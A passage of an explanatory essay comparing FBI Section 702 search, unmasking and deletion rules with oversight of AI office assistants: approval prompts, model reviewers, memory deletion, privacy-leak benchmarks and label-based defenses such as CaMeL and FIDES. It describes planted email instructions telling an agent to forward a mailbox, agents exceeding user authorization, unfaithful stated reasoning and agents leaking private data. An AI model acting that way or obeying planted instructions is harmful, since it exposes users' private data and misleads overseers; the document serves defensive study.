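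The rule relied on staff to recognize when their own searches were purely criminal. In two other Capitol cases, the people searching believed that the attack affected national security, so they saw no need for an order. The FBI later removed the default that treated every search as an intelligence query. If users said a search was purely criminal, the system blocked the results unless they reported having an order or claimed an exception. The rule was almost four years old when this block was in place.

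A requirement that covered every search about an American would be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to classify the motive. It would still depend on staff labeling Americans correctly.

### The case for and against a warrant

Supporters of such a requirement want a judge to find probable cause before an agency reads an American's communications. Goitein argues that the government cannot promise the court that it is not targeting particular Americans and then search the data for those same Americans. She also discounts the fall in FBI searches, because she considers 2021's extraordinary numbers a poor baseline. Searches by the other three agencies rose from 4,684 in 2022 to 7,845 in 2024. Together with the FBI's 5,518, that made 13,363 known warrantless searches in 2024.

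An independent judge would also correct a weakness of the current system, where the FBI's lawyers work for the agency that wants the information.

In 2023, the President's Intelligence Advisory Board gave the main arguments against requiring a warrant. It wrote that a query collects nothing new, that courts could not process so many requests in time, and that the government often lacks probable cause when it first needs to search. It also pointed out that no court had required a warrant for these queries, which was true until the Hasbajrami ruling of December 2024.

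The argument about volume is much weaker now than when the board wrote, because the FBI makes far fewer searches about Americans. Congress could reduce the burden further by requiring a warrant only to read the results of a search, as the 2018 rule did, since many searches return nothing.

The argument about probable cause is harder to answer. If the FBI knows only that the turbine engineer has agreed to meet the foreign officer, it can't tell whether the engineer is a spy, a possible recruit or a man who thinks he is meeting a customer. The FBI wants to search to find out, but it can't show probable cause that he is a spy before searching. A warrant rule could exempt searches the person consents to, but the FBI would be unlikely to ask a suspected spy for permission. A judge could instead apply the existing query standard. This would add independent review without requiring evidence the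 FBI doesn't yet have, although it would protect Americans less than a warrant would.

Congress has not settled the question. In April 2026 the House passed a renewal without a warrant requirement, according to Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). The bill, as printed in the Congressional Record, provided for a civil liberties review of FBI queries, but the Senate blocked it. In June Senator Ron Wyden proposed a nine-month renewal with a warrant requirement, and Senator John Cornyn objected, the campaign group Free Press reported.

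### How often people approve an agent's requests

An AI office assistant has no judge to ask for approval, but it can ask a person. Many agents show the user a prompt to allow or refuse a risky step before they take it. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of these prompts. The company was worried about approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing many harmless ones.

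The 93 percent approval rate, like the Deputy Director's few refusals, could reflect either careful review or inattention. Most steps in a coding task are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them. To find out whether users were paying attention, somebody would have to check how many of the approved steps they should have refused, as NSD does for the FBI.

Other data from Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggest that people ask for fewer approval prompts as they gain experience. New users let the coding agent run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the work. This can be sensible for code, because a programmer can usually undo a bad change. It helps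 less with private mail, because an employee who interrupts the assistant after it has opened the purchasing manager's letters to her sister cannot undo the intrusion.

The FBI's approvals work under much easier conditions than an AI agent's permission prompts. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people searched Section 702 data in the first year under RISAA, so the average user made roughly four to six searches about Americans that year. An office worker who got three permission prompts a week would see about 150 a year. The FBI also sends the request to a lawyer who has no personal need for the answer, while an agent's prompt normally goes to the employee who is waiting for the result.

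A firm that wants approval to be a real check should therefore keep approval requests rare and send the sensitive ones to someone else. For the late harbor contract, the request to search the purchasing manager's mail could go to a privacy officer or to the manager herself. She could probably have explained the nine delayed orders in less time than the assistant would need to read her mail.

### Reasons that cost nothing

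The FBI has also tried to automate part of the review. Its Office of Internal Auditing and a contractor built the Query Assistant, a training tool that they planned to launch in August 2025. A user enters a proposed search with its purpose and justification, and the tool rates the risk of a violation as low, medium or high. It explains the rating, flags terms that probably identify an American, and can compare the proposal with past violations that NSD reported to the court.

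The tool gives advice but does not approve anything. Some witnesses told the inspector general that it might still discourage proper searches, because a user who sees a high-risk rating might abandon the search instead of improving it. The developers were also considering using machine learning to help users write compliant justifications.

Having software supply suitable wording could undermine the purpose of the free-text box. The FBI replaced a menu with free text so that staff would have to recall the facts themselves. Supplied wording will make the written reasons look better even if the searches are no better, so an auditor would learn less from them.

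The problem is greater with an AI agent, because the model can write the whole reason. Suppose an FBI agent wanted to search for all 400 people at the turbine engineer's firm and needed five minutes to write a reason for each. That would take more than 33 hours, so the FBI agent would probably try to narrow the list. A language model could write all 400 reasons in a few minutes, and each could mention the person's job and suggest why a foreign officer might be interested in it. The result would be another batch job, but it would be harder to spot than the search for the campaign donors because no two reasons would be the same.

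Requiring a written reason filters out searches that a person does not think are worth five minutes, but it filters out almost none of a model's searches because a model can write a reason with almost no effort.

A model's stated reason may also leave out what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. The experiment shows that a coherent explanation can omit what changed the answer, but the percentages are a poor guide to a current assistant's error rate, because both models are now old and quiz questions are unlike office work.

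A firm could run a similar test on its own assistant. It could ask it the question about the late contract many times, and in half of the runs add a remark from the project manager that the purchasing manager has seemed distracted lately. If the assistant searched the purchasing manager's mail more often when the remark was included, but its reasons mentioned only the contract, the firm would know not to rely on those reasons.

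Written reasons can still be useful, but they need to contain something a program can check. The software could require the assistant to cite the messages that justify a search, and confirm that the assistant had read them before asking to search. In the contract case, the assistant would have to cite the nine orders that were waiting for the purchasing manager's signature. In the case of the 400 employees, it could cite a message about the engineer but nothing for the other 399.

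The firm could also restore some of the missing deterrent by allowing only a few searches for named people in each task. An assistant limited to three would have a reason to choose them carefully, and even if it chose poorly, it could not run 400.

### Models as approvers

A second model can review every request without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Anthropic's auto mode replaces many permission prompts with a model that decides whether the coding agent may take a step. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewing model into approving a step. It also withholds the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain planted instructions.

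In Anthropic's tests, the full system mistakenly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. It missed 17 percent, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user had authorized. The sample is small, so the rate is uncertain, but it is too high for a firm to rely on the reviewer alone to protect sensitive data. The test is also of little use for judging excessive reading, because auto mode lets the agent read and search files without asking the reviewer.

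An FBI lawyer decides largely from the analyst's written reason, while Anthropic's reviewer never sees the coding agent's reason. Each choice suits its setting, because an analyst has to spend time writing a reason and the lawyer can question them if it is weak, whereas a coding agent can produce a persuasive reason for anything.

But withholding the reason also removes facts that a reviewer needs to judge purpose. In the case of the late contract, the reviewer would see a question about a contract and then a search for an employee not named in the question. It would not know about the nine delayed orders, so it could refuse a search that had some justification, or guess that there was a good reason and allow it. The software could pass on only the order numbers and their status, taken directly from the firm's records, without the assistant's argument or any free text from the mailbox.

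A model that approves access requests may also make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if both are versions of the same model. Similarly, the FBI's lawyers could misread the query standard in the same way as their colleagues.

A firm can test any approver, human or model, by mixing in requests it knows are unjustified. It might add ten to every few hundred real requests, including a search for everyone on a long list and a search for a colleague's medical appointments labeled as scheduling. An approver who accepts 93 percent of all requests but refuses nine of those ten is probably reading them. If the approver accepts all ten, the approval step is adding delay without providing protection.

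## Masking, retention and deletion

Even a well-justified, carefully approved search leaves copies. An FBI agent who has looked up the turbine engineer may quote his messages in a report, and the originals stay in a store that other people can search. The minimization procedures govern both the report and the store.

### Who gets to see the name

The NSA usually masks Americans' names in its Section 702 reports, but it may name someone if, for example, the information is already public. A reader who needs a masked name can ask for it, and if a designated NSA official approves, the NSA reveals it only to that reader. The figures below come from ODNI.

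| Section 702 reports by the NSA | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that refer to a US person | 4,028 | 3,944 | 4,043 |
| Reports that mask at least one identity | 3,099 | 2,807 | 2,423 |
| Reports that openly name at least one | 1,243 | 1,531 | 2,000 |
| Identities unmasked later on request | 31,330 | 12,873 | 24,487 |

Some reports count in both middle rows because they mask one person and name another. The share of reports that openly name somebody rose from 31 to 49 percent in two years, and ODNI doesn't explain the increase. The last row is a poor measure of officials' interest in individuals, because "US persons" include companies and ODNI attributes the 2025 jump to a single report about attempts by foreign hackers to break into critical infrastructure.

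In 2025, officials made 14,174 unmasking requests to the intelligence agencies, not counting one agency whose figures are missing. The total includes requests about intelligence collected outside Section 702. The agencies approved 13,380 requests at least in part and refused 239 outright. The Justice Department and ODNI check whether the NSA's reports follow the rules, but the published figures do not show how many approved requests were unjustified.

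An office assistant can also mask names. When asked why the harbor contract was late, it can say that nine orders were held up in purchasing without naming the purchasing manager. But if the firm has only one purchasing manager, readers will still know who it means. Masking also leaves the original messages in place, so a later search can still reveal her name.

### How long a message may stay

Under its 2011 procedures, which the FISC described in a ruling that October, the NSA had to promptly destroy any message an analyst recognized as purely domestic, unless the agency's director made a written exception. It also had to destroy an American's foreign correspondence "at the earliest practicable point" if the correspondence contained neither foreign intelligence nor evidence of a crime.

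Both duties depended on somebody reading the message. If nobody did, it could be kept until five years after the yearly certification expired, which meant about six years for a message collected on the certification's first day. The NSA could keep an American's message indefinitely if its rules would have allowed a report to identify that person, or if the message contained evidence of a crime. The CIA could also hold Section 702 data in emergency backups that only technical staff could access, and it had to apply its minimization rules to anything it restored.

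### Ten messages in a sample

The FISC's 2011 ruling concerned messages the NSA collected by copying traffic as it crossed the internet, in addition to the data it got from email providers. The NSA's equipment picked up whole "transactions", each of which could contain several messages. If any of them mentioned a target's email address, the NSA got them all.

The government had said the NSA had never found a purely domestic message in this data. At the court's prompting, the NSA reviewed by hand a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the first half of 2011. Of these, 5,081 were bundles, and ten of those contained a message between people who were all in the United States. The NSA had collected more than 13.25 million transactions in those six months, so the court estimated that the NSA acquired 2,000 to 10,000 such bundles a year.

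The NSA did not estimate the domestic share of single-message transactions, but it said the share should be no higher than among the bundles. The court therefore applied the rate of 10 in 5,081 to about 11.9 million single messages. That gave roughly 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year. The figure rests on only ten cases and is best read as an upper limit.

The court accepted that the NSA could not separate the messages when it collected them, but objected to how the agency handled them afterward. An analyst could read a whole bundle, use one message and return the rest to the store. If the analyst recognized a purely domestic message, the whole bundle had to be deleted. Otherwise, the remaining messages stayed for at least five years with no mark to warn the next reader. The court wrote that this approach "tends to maximize the retention" of irrelevant information,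 and held that it satisfied neither the statute nor the Fourth Amendment.

The NSA then kept the riskiest bundles in a separate store until specially trained analysts had checked them for domestic messages. In 2017 the government stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, and RISAA now prohibits the practice, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

An office assistant has the same difficulty when it needs one line and the mail system returns a long thread. The court's reasoning suggests that a firm may accept the whole thread, but should discard the rest once the assistant has judged it irrelevant. This is much easier for the firm than it was for the NSA, because the original thread is still in the mailbox and the assistant can search again if it drops something useful.

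### Records that nobody could sort

In June 2018 the NSA (2018) announced that it was deleting every call detail record it had acquired since 2015 under FISA's business records provision. Its analysts had noticed irregularities in the data from phone companies, which had supplied some records the NSA had no authority to receive. The agency could not separate these from the lawful ones, so it deleted them all. Firstpost reported the number in *NSA is deleting more than 685 million call records obtained since 2015*.

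The NSA also said it had reviewed its intelligence reports to make sure they relied on properly received records. It didn't explain how, when it could not sort the records themselves. Presumably checking the few records behind a report is easier than checking hundreds of millions, but outsiders can't test the result.

The agency said it had fixed the cause of the problem, but it stopped using this authority in August 2019 and deleted the records it had acquired. The authority expired in March 2020.

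Precise deletion requires a record of each item's source and the permission under which the agent obtained it. A firm that discovers its assistant had no right to read a personnel folder will need to find every note and summary that drew on it. If the assistant's memory does not record the source of each note, the firm must either keep information the assistant should not have read or wipe the whole memory.

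### MI5's forgotten copies

On January 30, 2023, Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services, ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had held data unlawfully. The case concerned bulk datasets about people and their communications. MI5 had safeguards for retention, review and disposal but had not followed them in some parts of its computer systems.

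During the case, MI5 conceded that it had broken these safeguards between 2016 and 2019 and should have told its regulator, according to 11KBW (2023), a London barristers' chambers. Privacy International, which brought the case with another campaign group, Liberty, reports in *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* (2023) that the tribunal found "very serious failings" at the highest levels from as early as 2014.

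Euronews (2023) quotes the government's milder account, in which Home Secretary Suella Braverman told Parliament that MI5 had been entitled to hold the material but had kept "some small part" of it too long. The two accounts are compatible, since senior officials can fail badly over a small share of the data. The tribunal also found that MI5 had breached its duty of candour. Although the groups won the argument, the tribunal refused to quash any warrants or to order MI5 to delete unlawfully held data, a remedy that people in those datasets might have expected.

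MI5 did not apply its safeguards in some systems, so they did little good there. A firm would therefore benefit from listing every place its assistant can leave a copy of data before promising a deletion date.

### Where an agent leaves copies

| Place | What stays there | How to delete it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Everything the tools returned | End the session or cut the text | Inspect the next request to the model |
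| Long-term memory | Notes for later tasks | Remove the note and any summary of it | Search the store itself, then ask questions that only the note could answer |
| Caches | Temporary copies that save repeated work | Clear them or let them expire | Check the provider's settings and contract |
| Logs | Tool calls, results and sometimes the full context | Delete by date or by message | Search the logs and their backups |
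| Other agents | Whatever the assistant sent them | Have each recipient delete its copy | Find the recipients, then test each one |
| Model weights | Traces of text used in training | Retrain without the text | Test for traces, though a clean result proves little |

The context window is the easiest to clear because the surrounding program sends the model the relevant text with each request. If the program leaves out the purchasing manager's letters, the model no longer has them. A cache is harder to check because it often belongs to the company that runs the model.

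Model weights are the hardest place to delete data from. Training slightly adjusts a very large number of values in response to each text, so no single record holds the letters. The dependable remedy is to go back to a version of the model that never saw them and train again without them. Researchers have tried methods of "unlearning" that need less computation, but a model that stops repeating a text may still produce it in answer to a differently worded question. A firm can avoid the problem by keeping its assistant's logs out of training.

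The firm can test the other places by putting an invented fact in a test mailbox, giving the assistant a task that requires reading it, ordering the deletion, and then searching every store for the fact and paraphrases of it.

### Asking an assistant to forget

Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, tested deletion from long-term memory in a similar way. In each of 100 scenarios, an agent learned a chain of facts over several sessions, and the user then asked it to forget one. The researchers asked the agent about that fact before and after the request, and counted a success only if it had known the answer beforehand. Without this condition, a system with a poor memory would score well on deletion.

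The best system, a prototype called MilaMem, carried out 47 percent of the deletion requests. Letta carried out 19 percent, and the other three systems none. The zeros partly reflect how the test was set up. One of the three, Mem0, can delete individual records, but the software connecting it to the test did not offer that function. Another, HippoRAG 2, deletes only passages that match the request word for word. Whatever the cause, a user who asked any of these three systems, as tested, to forget a diagnosis would not have it deleted.

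Even MilaMem's successes were incomplete. It hides the chosen memories from search but keeps them in a raw log, and its confirmation does not cover other mentions of the same fact. This is closer to masking than to deletion. Users also cannot rely on the assistant to tell them what it has stored. When Goel and colleagues tested how fully and accurately agents reported their memories, the systems scored between 66 and 84 percent.

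Stopping information from entering the memory worked better. Goel and colleagues had a language model screen each new item against a user's rule, such as a ban on keeping health information. The share of prohibited facts that MilaMem could later recall fell from as much as 100 percent to at most 15.6 percent. The screen also discarded about 15.5 percent of the facts it should have kept. That loss is tolerable for an office assistant that can look most things up again, but more serious for an assistant whose memory holds the only copy.

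### Small leaks over many tasks

Information that stays in memory can turn up in a later task where it doesn't belong. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured this with ten invented people, who had an average of 147 personal facts each. They gave models all of a person's facts along with tasks such as applying for a bank loan. A fact could be necessary for one task and improper to reveal in another.

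The measure is the share of facts that a model reveals at least once in a task where it should not. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after 40, and to 25.1 percent when the model did each task five times. GPT-4o's rate over five runs was lower, at 14.8 percent, but it also shared less of the necessary information. Telling models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to respond by sharing everything or nothing.

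The measure can only rise with use, even if the model behaves no worse in the fortieth task than in the first. If a model reveals a certain fact with probability *p* each time, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an assistant has a 2 percent chance of leaking data on each task, the chance of at least one leak is 55 percent after 40 tasks. A leak rate that looks small in a single test can therefore be unacceptable in an assistant that someone uses every day.

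The exact percentages deserve less weight because the models date from 2025 or earlier and GPT-5 itself supplied the labels for what was improper. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many labels are missing from the released data, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Training can also change the violation rate greatly. On the same benchmark, a training method in *It Takes Two* (2026) kept a small model's violations below 5 percent after 48 tasks, compared with about 26 percent before training. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful had the opposite effect.

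Goel and colleagues also measured leaks from working memory systems, using a newer model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. With MilaMem, the agent improperly revealed information in 57.6 percent of 729 writing tasks. When a second model withheld sensitive memories unless the task clearly needed them, that figure fell to 31.8 percent, and the share of helpful answers fell from 74.9 to 70.1 percent. The reduction in leaks justifies the small loss of helpfulness, but leaking in nearly a third of tasks is still far too often for an assistant that writes to clients.

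Rules about single facts miss secrets that can be inferred from several facts together. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built 288 cases in which no single conversation revealed a secret but the whole history did. In one illustration, a user mentions an appointment date and a booking code at different times, and a public directory later links the code to a counseling program. The agent might then mention the counseling in something as ordinary as a packing list.

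With six memory systems, a small model stated the full secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9 to 13.9 percent of cases. A filter that screened each item on arrival would probably have accepted a date or a code. A time limit could help, because the assistant might delete the date before it had the information needed to interpret the code. But if it has already written the packing list, anyone who has read the list will still have the information after the assistant's memory is deleted.

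### A purpose for the model itself

A model trained on a firm's data could later be used for another purpose, even if the firm deletes the data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, give the example of a hospital that trains a model on patients' voices to detect psychiatric illness. The patients agreed to this to improve care. The hospital could then sell the model to an insurer, which could use it to assess people who telephone about a policy. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict the sale, although it applies when the insurer assesses an applicant.

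Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, a philosopher and a legal scholar, propose that organizations may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which they collected the training data. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset would have to prove what those purposes were. Developers whose models have a high risk of harmful reuse would also have to register them with a public authority. The proposal would protect both the patients and the insurer's callers, which a right to delete one's own data cannot do.

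An older objection to purpose limitation is that large datasets are valuable for their unexpected findings, so fixing a purpose in advance would prevent useful research. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that limits on the finished model would encourage research by guarding against abuse of its results. Their reply is persuasive for the hospital if the stated purpose is "medical care", because the researchers could still discover that the recordings also reveal heart disease. If the purpose were "detecting depression", they would need new permission to use that discovery.

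Like the Section 702 certifications, the proposal therefore depends on how broadly people may word the purpose. It is also hard to apply to the general language models behind most assistants, because their training text comes from many sources with different purposes, and a developer could hardly prove the purpose of each one. The rule is more practical when a firm further trains a model on its own mail. It could allow a model trained on purchasing correspondence to draft orders, but forbid using that model to predict which employees will fall ill.

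### Deleting data without deleting the evidence

Deletion can also destroy the evidence that someone broke the rules. OODA Loop's *NSA deletes years of call records, says it exceeded legal limit* (2018) pointed out that the NSA's purge might violate court orders to preserve evidence for privacy lawsuits. The purge could deprive people of proof that the agency had held their records unlawfully.

A firm has the same problem with the log of the 2,400 messages its assistant read in the purchasing manager's mailbox while looking into the late contract. If the firm deletes the log at once, neither she nor an auditor can find out what the assistant read, but if it keeps the log forever, more people may eventually read her messages there than would have read them in her mailbox.

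The firm can ease the conflict by separating the record of what the assistant did from the content it read. It might keep the full text in a store that only auditors can open, for a fixed period such as the 180 days within which NSD must audit an FBI query. It would then delete the text but keep the time, the task, the search terms and the identification number of each message. An auditor could still see that the assistant had opened 2,400 messages from one employee, and could read any that remained in the mailbox.

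Under this arrangement, a complaint that arrives in the eighth month may depend on a message that no longer exists. The firm would also have to suspend deletion if a court ordered it to preserve evidence, and should then move the data to where the assistant can't access it.

Deletion records also need careful wording, because they can reveal what was deleted. The entry "Deleted 14 notes about the purchasing manager's medical treatment" proves that the firm kept its promise to her, but everyone who reads the log learns from it that she was having treatment. "Deleted notes 301 to 314 at the subject's request" would be enough, provided that the auditors checked the notes before the firm deleted them.

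## Tracking data through an agent with labels

A firm can delete every note that drew on the purchasing manager's mail only if its software recorded where each note came from. Information flow control keeps such a record by attaching labels to data. When one of the agent's tools reads a message, a program labels the message, and anything the agent derives from it inherits the label. Before data leaves the system, the program checks its label against a rule. The idea dates from the 1970s, but researchers have only recently begun to build agents around it.

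### Two labels and a rule for combining them

Most designs label data for confidentiality (who may read it) and integrity (whether an outsider could have tampered with it). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers and an integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted".

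Labels are ordered by strictness, and data may move only toward stricter ones. A short list of readers is stricter than a longer list that contains it. "Untrusted" is stricter than "trusted" because a program can safely do fewer things with untrusted data. Some labels can't be ranked against each other. For example, a label that lets only the employee and the client read a message is neither more nor less strict than one that lets only the employee and a colleague read it.

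If each piece of data has an integrity label *t* and a set of readers *R*, the rule for combining two pieces is

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where t₁ ⊔ t₂ is trusted only if both t₁ and t₂ are. Anything the agent writes from two messages may therefore go only to people who could read both, and one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted.

The program can then make two checks before a tool call. It lets the agent send data with readers *R* to a set of recipients *Q* only if

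Q ⊆ R

which means that every recipient is a permitted reader. It also allows an action with real consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data.

For the meeting with the client and two colleagues, the labels might look like this:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| A shared calendar of free hours | Trusted | Employee, both colleagues, client |
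| The email about the hospital | Untrusted | Employee, the colleague who wrote it |
| An invitation based on the request and calendar | Trusted | Employee, both colleagues, client |
| An invitation based on all three | Untrusted | Employee, the colleague who wrote the email |

The program would send the invitation based on the request and calendar. It would block the one also based on the email, because the client and the second colleague are not permitted readers of the email. The program does not check the wording, so the assistant cannot disclose the diagnosis by paraphrasing it. For the same reason, the program would block that invitation even if it said only "Unavailable on Thursday".

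### CaMeL: a planner that never sees the mail

An ordinary agent keeps everything in one context window. After it has read a single confidential email, everything it writes carries that email's label. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models to keep planted instructions away from the one that makes decisions. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this idea. It would arrange the client meeting as follows:

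1. A "privileged" model receives the employee's request and a list of tools, but none of the mail. It writes a short program that fetches the calendars, finds the client's last message about meeting times, picks a slot and sends the invitation.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, a "quarantined" model with no tools reads the email and returns a value such as "mornings".
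4. The interpreter records that "mornings" came from the client's email and that the chosen slot depends on it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with a policy and refuses any call the policy forbids.

Suppose the client's email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox. Only the quarantined model reads the email, and that model can't send anything or change the program. The instruction could still make the model return "evenings", and the assistant would then propose a bad time.

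The privileged model can write alternatives into the program in advance, but it can't revise the plan after seeing what the tools return. CaMeL is therefore a poor fit for requests such as "do whatever my manager's email asks".

CaMeL's policies also apply to only one step at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that they cannot naturally express rules about a whole run, particularly rules that something must eventually happen, such as a promise to delete all notes by the end of a task.

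The records can get lost when one agent delegates to another. If each agent runs its own copy of CaMeL, text from an email can end up inside the instruction that one agent gives the next. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) proposes a shared interpreter that sends such values separately from the instruction and keeps their history attached. But the paper's tests used a policy that permits everything, so they do not show how well agents would work under data restrictions.

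### FIDES: hiding text behind a name

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the planner work step by step and hides only data that would make the label on the planner's context stricter. FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, such as "#read_emails_0". The planner can tell a tool to send the variable's contents to someone without reading them itself.

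Some tasks depend on the content of the emails. Suppose the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner asks a quarantined model whether any of them does, and the software forces the answer to be yes or no. An instruction planted in an email could make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot carry an order to forward the mailbox. A firm's policy may therefore let the planner see the answer and act on it. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar without seeing them.

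The planner may also open a variable and read it in full. Its context then takes on the variable's label, and the policy may block later actions.

Microsoft (2026) has added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents, as an experimental feature.

### The designs of 2026

Planners in the earlier systems weren't given the policies that restricted them, so they often triggered refusals they could have avoided. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and gives the planner the labels and rules. The planner can also ask a person to vouch for an untrusted email. If the email lists ten jobs, the person can approve the email once instead of approving each job, but any planted instruction they overlook would also be trusted.

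*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to help an agent continue after a refusal. The software lists permitted ways forward, such as getting an approval or removing confidential details. The agent can also open a temporary branch to read a risky page, return a few values in a fixed format and discard the rest. APPA checks a call against both the data the agent already has and the data the call would fetch. If a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step, checking only the agent's existing labels would not reveal the problem until the email had been sent.

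*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) examines a problem closer to purpose limitation, in which an agent discloses private data without any planted instruction. In one case, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnosis. Mark's former wife, Emily, creates a shared page and asks Jane to fill in a section of professional notes. The agent treats the request as ordinary teamwork and writes about Mark's health.

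FlowSeal labels each sensitive record with its owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share something, regardless of the agent's reasoning. If necessary, a separate model that cannot see the conversation compares the outgoing text with the protected records. FlowSeal cut leakage under this attack from 52.2 to 0.5 percent. The comparison would also let "Unavailable on Thursday" through, which a strict label rule would have to block. But the system can guarantee only that the comparison takes place, because the model may judge it wrongly.

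In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a small programming language for agents and proved, with a computer checking the proofs, that every program written in it respects its labels, apart from stated exceptions. They then built an agent called Randori in that language.

### What the tests measured

The table below gives each system's results. The rows are not fairly comparable because the tests, models and policies differ. The CaMeL figures come from *SecureClaw* (2026), which reran CaMeL's released code to compare it with a rival system.

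| System | Test | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 41 to 59 percent, depending on the setting | 0 |
| Prudentia | AgentDojo, with o4-mini | 73.2 percent, with about 19 human approvals in total | 0, if people refuse harmful requests |
| Randori | AgentDojo, banking tasks only | About as many as CaMeL without its policy checks | 2 of 1,296 |
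| APPA | AgentThreatBench, with three models | 64.2 to 76.7 percent | 0 of 720 |
| APPA | Bench-Corp, with the same models | 87 to 91 percent | 0 of 600 |
| FlowSeal | Three privacy benchmarks | 72.4 percent | 0 to 3.3 percent of protected items leaked |

The early systems greatly reduced the number of tasks an agent completed. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41 to 59 percent of tasks, while an undefended agent completed 70 to 99 percent of the same tasks. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger model, which made fewer mistakes with variables. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. For the median task, CaMeL also needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

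Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons with an undefended agent are misleading, since many real products ask a person before every consequential step. When it had to ask for these approvals, an ordinary agent running on o3-mini finished 24.3 percent of tasks without help, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 59.1 percent for Prudentia. This is a good argument for labels in an office where employees approve nearly everything they see, because labels leave them fewer requests to approve.

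The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look because Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Their result shows that FIDES enforces its labels, but not that a firm could choose labels as well without knowing the attacks in advance. AgentDojo's attacks are also becoming outdated. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the newer models Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash resisted all 20 of the benchmark's banking attacks with no defense. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests for this reason.

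Their own comparison has a different weakness. On Bench-Corp, which they wrote, their versions of FIDES completed fewer than half the tasks and let 26 to 35 percent of attacks succeed, but the policies they gave FIDES left out many of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as which exact recipient may get a file. On the older AgentThreatBench, one version of FIDES completed more tasks than APPA with one of the three models, although many attacks succeeded against it when the prompt encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions.

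### When everything becomes confidential

Labels can only get stricter as an agent combines data. This is called label creep, and it is severe in a mailbox. Suppose the assistant reads one thread between the employee and the client, another between the employee and a colleague, and a third between the employee and a supplier. Only the employee is allowed to read all three, so the assistant can no longer write to anyone else.

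One remedy is to split the work among several agents so that a confidential message affects only the agent that reads it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of abstract tasks to test this. Fewer tool calls became confidential when agents could pass data directly to each other instead of through a coordinator. Using more agents and giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them also helped. But in well-connected systems the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.

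Even the best arrangement left many calls with a confidential label, which was almost inevitable because the simulation had no way to remove labels. The simulation also involved no language models. It does show that the layout alone makes a modest difference. When 4 of 20 tool calls introduced confidential data, the common layouts without direct links lost only about 3 to 5 percentage points more than the ideal one.

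Someone therefore has to approve releases, which computer scientists call declassification. A rule for releases can specify what may go out, who may approve it, where and when. In *Agent libOS* (2026), an approval works once and applies only to one exact message and recipient. APPA's approvals are similar. This would prevent staff from getting approval for one search and then entering another, as happened at the FBI, but neither system can control what a recipient does with the message.

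Prudentia lets a person vouch for a whole email's trustworthiness but deliberately offers no similar way to approve the release of all its private data, because Kolluri and colleagues reason that whether a disclosure is proper depends too much on the situation. That seems right for the hospital email. The colleague might agree to let the client know that he is away on Thursday but still object to any mention of the hospital.

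FlowSeal's prompts steer the agent toward asking the data's owner for consent. Here the owner would be the colleague, not the employee waiting for the invitation.

### Leaks through choices

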